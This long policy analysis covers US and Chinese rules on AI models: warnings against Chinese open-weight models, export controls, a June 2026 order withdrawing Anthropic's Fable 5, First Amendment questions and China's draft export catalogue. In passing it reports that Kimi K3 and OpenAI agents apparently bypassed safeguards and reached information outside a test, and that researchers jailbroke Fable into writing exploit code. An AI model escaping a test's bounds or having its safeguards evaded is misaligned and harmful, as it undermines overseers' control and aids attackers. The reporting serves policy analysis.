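Ball said he had been predicting such a policy, not recommending it. On the Sunday he wrote that several departments, NASA and Congress had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, "citing ill-justified claims of danger", and that regulated companies had taken this as a signal to avoid it too. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, replied that he wasn't sure whether Ball was "confessing to a regulatory capture strategy" or predicting one. Sacks said using regulatory uncertainty against competitors was unacceptable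 either way.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Ball a "village idiot". He also pointed out that the restrictions on DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, came from an act of Congress, according to The Western Journal's *Pentagon Official Calls Ex-White House AI Architect 'Village Idiot'*. This answers Ball on the military's limits but not on those of the other departments Ball listed.

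Ball's description of the existing limits as "ill-justified" makes his account more plausible, though he wrote it in a follow-up after the criticism began. Whatever he meant, he identified a real weakness in official warnings. A bank's compliance staff may drop a model because an agency hints at a backdoor, without anyone having to prove that one exists. Publishing the tests behind each warning would make the warnings harder to abuse.

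The Chinese state media outlet Global Times wrote that Ball had accused models such as Kimi of "strategic blindness". According to The Decoder, he instead used the phrase to explain why the Chinese government allows such powerful models to be released, and called Kimi itself "a very good model".

### Protectionism, start-ups and criminals

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and some analysts told Mint that the two companies just want to eliminate competition. Sacks agrees with them. China's embassy in Washington said the disclosure plan politicises trade and technology, and the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said it would override companies' commercial judgement. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a Global Times article, describes American warnings as a campaign of "fear, uncertainty and doubt".

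One of that article's examples is a security firm's allegation that Kimi K3 bypassed safeguards and reached information outside a test. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in July, so the behaviour is not evidence of Chinese design, but it is still a reason to test the model. A warning can be true even if it has a commercial motive, but the motive is a reason to prefer narrow rules, because a ban in government systems would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from far less competition than a ban in every company. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes this view. He favours "safeguards, not suppression", with rules for government systems, sensitive data and what large American platforms distribute.

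A wider ban would hurt start-ups most. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI start-up Lindy have praised Chinese models for cutting costs. At the measured prices, a start-up that runs 100,000 tasks a month would pay $94,000 with Kimi K3, $104,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $180,000 with Opus 4.8, so the harm from a ban depends on which American model could do the work instead. Companies that need to alter the weights would lose more, because a closed model cannot replace that ability at any price.

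Limits on American companies would do almost nothing to reduce crime, as Amodei argued in July. The committees describe an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Both are good reasons for banks to fix their software, but they don't justify stopping DoorDash from using Kimi.

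There is also an economic case for limits. CNAS (2026) argued in August that the spread of Chinese models among American companies displaces American open-source developers. If so, a ban would help those developers only where their own models were good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

### Building American open models

The committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model with the price and performance the market wants. They proposed a national initiative to give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and federal agencies as reliable customers. Uren considers this the best idea in their report, since attempts to hold back Chinese developers have not worked as hoped.

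The initiative would also include "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. In effect, OpenAI and Anthropic would let domestic competitors distil their models, which their terms now forbid. Open developers could gain a lot, because distillation is among the methods that helped Chinese companies catch up. But OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping to train cheaper substitutes for their own products, so they would probably want payment or some other benefit.

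A more modest bill before Congress, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote the use of qualifying American open models at home and abroad and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Congress advanced the bill on 1 September, but it is not yet law. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes both parts of the bill, and Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls the combination a double standard. Announcements about Chinese models would be more credible if officials tested American models the same way and published those results too.

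Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not leave their development to China. This would do little to prevent misuse, because people could remove the refusals from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one, and criminals could choose either. But for ordinary companies, an American model that resists hijacking and writes sound code would be a real improvement.

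The leading American developers want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that Congress grant it to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. A start-up could then plan its products around the next American release, which it cannot do while companies publish weights only when it suits them. Competition between companies that host the models would keep prices low.

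The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. To beat it that day, Anthropic would have had to publish a model better than Claude Fable 5.1 had been three months earlier, while customers were still paying for models of that class.

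Publishing the weights would also make distillation easier, because Anthropic could not stop it by banning accounts. A model with Fable's hacking skills might fail the risk evaluation, which would delay the schedule and leave start-ups waiting. The trade is more plausible with models that are six months or a year old. These would attract companies that want an American supplier and can accept weaker performance, but most customers who now choose Kimi or DeepSeek for performance at a low price would have little reason to switch.

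## American export controls on models and weights

Export controls cover what leaves the United States, unlike the limits on Chinese models, which cover what Americans bring in. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. The controls don't apply to published weights, so the government has far more power over a closed model than over one that anyone can download.

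### When sharing a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover almost everything in the United States, American products anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology.

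An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on how BIS classifies it, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

"Technology" in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a model's weights the clearest fit for this definition, because they are the technology itself.

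Published information falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Software or technology counts as published once the public can get it, for instance from a website, without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because requiring a licence to send a file to China achieves nothing if anyone there can download it. A developer can therefore take its own weights outside the EAR by publishing them. This is less certain for a model such as Llama 4, whose licence attaches conditions to passing on the weights.

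If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the EAR treats this as an export to India, even if nothing leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens and permanent residents, because they don't count as foreign persons.

A release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is a theoretical chance of access. The deemed-export rule also does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

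For similar reasons, BIS did not treat the remote use of software as an export. A customer in Paris who uses a program on an American server receives its results but not the program. BIS took this position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies widely relied on them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. It had not become law by mid-November.

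### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. That much training would take roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 100 days, running at 40% of their peak speed.

Sending such weights to any foreign country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for destinations outside a short list of allies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception, but not for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips made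 with American technology.

Open-weight models needed no licence at any size. A company in the United Arab Emirates that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to copy the weights to a data centre in India, but not to post them on Hugging Face, where anyone in India or China could download them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open development uncontrolled. Closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model were also exempt, so each strong open release could have freed some closed models from the rule.

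BIS also tried to involve cloud companies. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* warned that a company renting out computers to train a controlled model could be helping to break the law if the customer later took the weights abroad without a licence.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. But the text stayed in the regulations. In May 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the announcement itself counted as a rule, so the department should have submitted it to Congress. BIS removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

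For 18 months, American regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement for closed weights that nobody enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department chose a broader measure instead of reviving this requirement, which would not have stopped foreigners from using Claude because Claude's weights stay on the servers that run it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw it had found. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw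 the model, and that Anthropic refused.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Wilful violations of the export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

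BIS calls such a document an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell one company privately that the company needs a licence, and it takes effect without public consultation. The department had often used such letters for chips. One in April 2025 stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence and led the company to take a $5.5 billion charge, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Earlier letters usually concerned particular buyers or countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

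The order also cut off allies. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On the same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The administration had already set up voluntary pre-release testing through an executive order of 2 June.

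The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

Sacks had said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic called it minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and by 24 June the government had not publicly explained its concern. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld almost nothing from attackers, who could have used a downloaded copy of Kimi.

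### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. Before broadly releasing a model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both. It will quickly tell them about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

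As part of the settlement, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter interrupts customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick warned in his letter that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site. The department could send another letter even without such a warning.

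### The legal grounds and the objections

Bloomberg published the 12 June letter four days after Anthropic received it. The department relied on two powers in the letter. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

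The military intelligence power is a poor match for an order that covered every foreigner, including civilians from allied countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. The letter also did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

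The interim-control power raises a different problem because the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To qualify as technology, information must be required to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter named no such item.

Both grounds also depend on whether using a model is an export. Harvard Law Review argues that it probably isn't, because a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The government could reply that users can distil a model by collecting enough of its answers, as Anthropic itself has complained. But BIS does not treat object code as a deemed export merely because someone might reverse-engineer the source code from it. The distillation argument is even weaker, because reverse engineering can recover much of the original program, whereas distillation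 produces a different model with some of the same skills.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. If Claude gave a foreigner working instructions for a controlled cyber tool, the answer itself could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including harmless ones, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. That point was in dispute, and the letter restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs.

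The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, since showing someone the weights probably releases technology. But applying it to them could have kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards away from the model.

Officials could have written a narrower control. Mayer Brown points out that BIS has a temporary category for items it has not yet classified, and could use it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Other developers would then know in advance whether a control applied to them.

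### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control law, that no existing classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some government controls.

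The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge decided whether access to a model is an export. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption.

A future court challenge will be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts the department's export control decisions from the law that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions. A plaintiff would have to argue that the department had no power to issue the order or that the order violated the Constitution. A short-lived order may also end before a court can rule, as this one did.

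### An off switch for closed models

The June order showed that a government can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours. Some people want governments to have this power. Days before the letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The power to withdraw a model would be valuable if the model really could help people cause a disaster, but it doesn't extend to models whose weights have already been openly released.

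But the order had few of the protections Amodei asked for. The government published no evidence and no standard for when it would act. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the fastest and least accountable tool the administration had. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every model has flaws that need fixing, so the government could use the same reasoning against any American developer.

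Some observers also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But OpenAI also had to limit its next release, which makes it less likely that officials cared only about Anthropic, although they asked OpenAI rather than ordering it.

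Foreign customers worried about losing access to American models. At the G7 summit in June, France's President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. National Law Review notes that the United States can't cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, which are also cheaper. Stefanie Kam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) that American companies could adapt to a narrow directive, but a sweeping one could push innovation abroad while China advanced.

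IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington was not targeting Europe. It notes that Americans lost the models too, and says the order probably covered all foreigners because export control was the only tool available. This is a reasonable account of the motive, but a hospital in Lyon that depends on Claude would lose access whatever officials intended.

It is unclear how many customers left because of the order, since no public figures count them separately and Chinese models were already gaining users before June because of their price and quality. The order did give customers a concrete reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup, even if they still preferred Claude for daily work.

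### Could the government forbid publication?

BIS wrote the exclusion for published information and can narrow it, as it did in 2020 for files that machines use to make guns. Those files remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of powerful models would let BIS require a licence before an American developer uploaded them. The developer would then probably sue under the First Amendment, citing two cases about encryption.

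In the 1990s American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts are especially reluctant to allow.

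The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended before it ruled. The opinion has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely, as Lawfare explains. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, and said that judges should weigh national security against free speech. By then the government had relaxed the rules to let people post encryption source code after notifying officials.

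The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Supporters of this view can say that weights are information and researchers publish them so that others can study and build on them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records, the Supreme Court held that creating and sharing information is speech.

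The best reply is that people can read source code but can't read weights. Bernstein won because programmers learn from each other's code, and the judges expressly left open whether object code is protected. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* quotes a similar reason from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court protected code because it often conveys information that "a human being" can understand. Nobody can look at Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers and understand what information they contain. Researchers can extract some meaning from weights with special tools, but most people download them to run the model.

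Even if weights are speech, the government could still restrict them. *The Once and Future Fable 5* points out that the law already regulates many things that are technically speech. In *Corley*, the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. Under the court's test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, such as preventing cyberattacks, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

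The gap between the restricted model and open ones would then matter in court, because a judge could ask what a ban achieved if an equally strong Chinese model were already available. In a comparable case in 1979, the government won a temporary order blocking a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The government would have a much stronger argument for restricting a model that was far ahead of every open one.

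A ban on downloading Chinese weights would also raise a First Amendment issue, because Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, even from a company like Moonshot in Beijing that has no First Amendment rights itself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from other countries. That case concerned political writing that people wanted to read, so it helps a researcher more than it helps a company that wants to run a customer service model.

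*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, though it considers it unclear whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and required prompt review by a court. A licence for weights with similar protections would be much easier to defend than a secret letter with no deadline. It would also suit a government with good evidence, since the government would have to show that evidence to a judge.

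### What controls can reach before and after publication

| Point of control | What the government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Require licences for chips and for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Smuggling, and chips made in China |
| Unpublished weights | Require licences to send them abroad or show them to foreign staff | BIS has removed its specific control, and thieves ignore licences |
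| Closed service | Order the provider to cut off foreigners | Courts have not decided whether access is an export |
| Publication | Require permission before release | Needs a new rule, which courts might strike down |
| Published weights | Restrict chips, and Americans' help to foreign military intelligence | Private copies keep working |

Chips are the earliest point of control, and BIS extended its controls on them in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere, especially in South-East Asia. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide companies based in China with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers on a significant scale have 90 days to get a licence if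 they want to continue.

This rule depends on the physical chip, so it has a firmer basis than the June order, which covered customers who received no American hardware. The rule's authority can still be challenged, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of this rental. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that position as a ban nobody could see.

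Controls on chips can also affect weights. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case. One condition was a promise from cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on the chips, which is useful only if the department can detect violations.

The timing of an export order matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The June letter arrived three days after Fable's release, and Anthropic could still comply because it held the only authorised copies. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have come too late. A government that wants to stop an open release has to test the model and decide before the weights are published.

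Once the weights are public, the developer has nothing left to license. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. A Chinese company needs many chips to serve a published model to millions of people, and the November rule could limit how many American chips it rents. The EAR also restricts Americans' support for foreign military intelligence, even when the product involved is not subject to the regulations. An American engineer who adapted a downloaded model for a Chinese military intelligence agency could therefore break the law.

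A criminal could run Kimi K3 on its smallest recommended set-up of eight chips, which is far below the November threshold, and a criminal inside the United States would not be exporting anything. Just Security notes that controls on open models would do little about misuse within the United States and would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access for everyone else.

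## China's draft export controls on AI models

American export rules do not cover published model weights or require developers to get permission before publishing them. In October 2026 China proposed requiring licences to export its most powerful models, including open-weight ones. The draft provides for quick approval of open-source work, so it may change little at first, but it would let the Chinese government block a release before anyone could download it.

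### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

The Chinese government encourages companies to publish models it cannot recall, which seems odd given that it censors the internet. Cheung and Wang trace the policy partly to a shortage of computing power. Chinese companies cannot match American spending on chips, but if they publish their models, developers around the world will improve the models at their own expense.

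Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's lead rests partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Once a model's weights are public, Huawei or any other chipmaker can adapt its own chips and software to run that model well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that Chinese products are quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, although production is still limited and it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

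Beijing also wants influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. China can offer them free models immediately. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that take the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". That may be optimistic. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, but a country can use Qwen without adopting any Chinese rule.

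Open weights also free Chinese banks and government bodies from relying on foreign suppliers that could cut them off. A closed model from a Chinese provider would keep their data in China, but the provider could still withdraw the model.

### Scholars' worries and a scheme with three tiers

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Gu Lingyun of Peking University expressed concern there that nobody can recall published weights or see where altered copies go, but also described open weights as infrastructure with implications for China's sovereignty.

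Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to forbid the publication of certain weights, including those of any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion about computer systems would cover almost every strong coding model.

At the roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay unpublished or be open only within strict limits. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining this approach to the public.

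In meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, China's Commerce Ministry had already discussed restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced AI models, perhaps only future ones, according to a Reuters report in 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*. A Financial Times report in 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」* adds that the ministry considered limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreigners use the models through the cloud. Some companies warned that the stricter options could slow China's AI development.

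### What Announcement 48 covers

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce and Science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 more entries: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 6 of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted, which would need a licence to export.

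The table gives the main AI entries, based on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Subject | Prohibited | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Capable tools that write malicious code and alter it to escape detection | Capable tools that help find software flaws |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on China's "important data" |
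| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure | Agents above set levels of skill in planning, tool use and similar tasks |
| Large models | – | Weights, source code and designs of models that pass any of three thresholds |
| Hardware | – | Certain chip designs, and methods of linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

Like Chen's tiered proposal, the draft would leave most AI technology free to export. But it is less strict on frontier models, because it offers open-source developers automatic licences, whereas Chen proposed a security assessment.

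The ministries immediately required companies to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, permits its use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the Commerce Ministry can add other cases. Exporters must report the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). They must also register exports that they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

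Registration gives the government information but is not a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which officials demanded registration during consultation on the draft. It links the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Beijing used a security review to reverse that purchase. Once the new catalogue is in force, Beijing could refuse an export licence for a similar deal.

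### The thresholds for large models

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule on closed weights.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

No model currently meets the computing test. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. More models meet the size test because most Chinese companies use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on each piece of text. This saves computing but leaves the total number of parameters high.

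Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 95 billion of which are active at a time, as its name indicates. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. The model would therefore have to be trained on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

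In October ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had models near or above 1 trillion, and their next ones could well exceed 2 trillion. A developer could also choose a slightly smaller design to stay below the threshold.

The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It refers to public evaluations by major testing organisations and large industry platforms, without specifying which ones. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. Leaderboards often rank the same models differently, and a popular but fairly weak model could qualify on use alone.

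### Is training on "important data" also required?

Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft as covering models that were trained on such data and also meet the size or ranking test. On that reading, the draft would not cover a model of any size if its developer had used no important data.

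The wording of the draft, as the law firms set it out, supports a different reading, in which either the thresholds or training on important data is enough to bring a model under the controls. Akin lists training on important data separately from the three thresholds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model can be exempt from the data rule if the important data were lawfully public, or if they made up no more than 0.1% of its training material and the developer meets several other conditions. An exempt model is still subject to the thresholds, but if both tests had to be met, the exemption would take it out of the controls altogether.

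### Kimi K3 and a slightly smaller model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test whatever data Moonshot used. But the draft excludes technology that is already public, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, so anyone could keep sending them abroad. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign company K3's unpublished training code or the versions of the model it saved during training.

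Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, trained on ordinary data with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It meets neither the computing test nor the size test, so whether the export controls apply depends on its ranking.

| Test | Kimi K3 | New model with 1.9 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP | No | No |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| Global top ten at export | Not needed, since K3 passes on size | Depends on the leaderboard and the date |
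| Already public | Weights yes, training code no | No |
| Result | Weights free, unpublished technology needs a licence | Free unless it ranks in the top ten |

Whether a model needs a licence could depend heavily on when the company uploads its weights. No leaderboard will have ranked the model on launch day, but if the company first sells access through its API for two weeks, as Moonshot tends to, the model may enter a top ten before the upload and then need a licence. The ministries could prevent this by counting a developer's own test results, but they would then have to rely on the developer to report them.

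### What the draft leaves free

The Commerce Ministry said on 16 October that the need for a licence depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A developer in Beijing would therefore need no licence to serve a customer in Nairobi through an API, app or website, but would need one to install the same model on the customer's own servers.

The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's device, but does not define "lightweight". Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, suggests the term may mean compressed models on laptops or self-contained office servers. A compressed version of a very large model can still be powerful, so the definition will affect how much companies can send abroad without asking permission.

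The ministry promises automatic licences for some restricted exports. These would cover open-source releases, models that Chinese companies run in their own data centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could go ahead once registered.

China does not yet have a procedure for issuing automatic technology licences. It has issued automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and Colville notes that these usually take ten working days. A similar wait would barely affect Moonshot, which already leaves 11 or 12 days between launching a model and publishing its weights, but it would matter more to a company that wanted to publish weights on launch day.

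### Whether a first upload is an export

The exclusion for public technology does not clearly help a developer whose model is still private. The weights become public only when the developer uploads them, so the upload itself may be the export that needs permission.

The ministry's promise of automatic licences supports this view. It listed open-source release among several kinds of technology export that would get such a licence, and the licence would be pointless if publishing weights were not an export. The ministry also applied the exclusion to technology that has "already" entered the public domain. Under the final rules, the developer of a restricted model would probably need an automatic licence before first uploading the weights, and nobody would need one to copy them afterwards.

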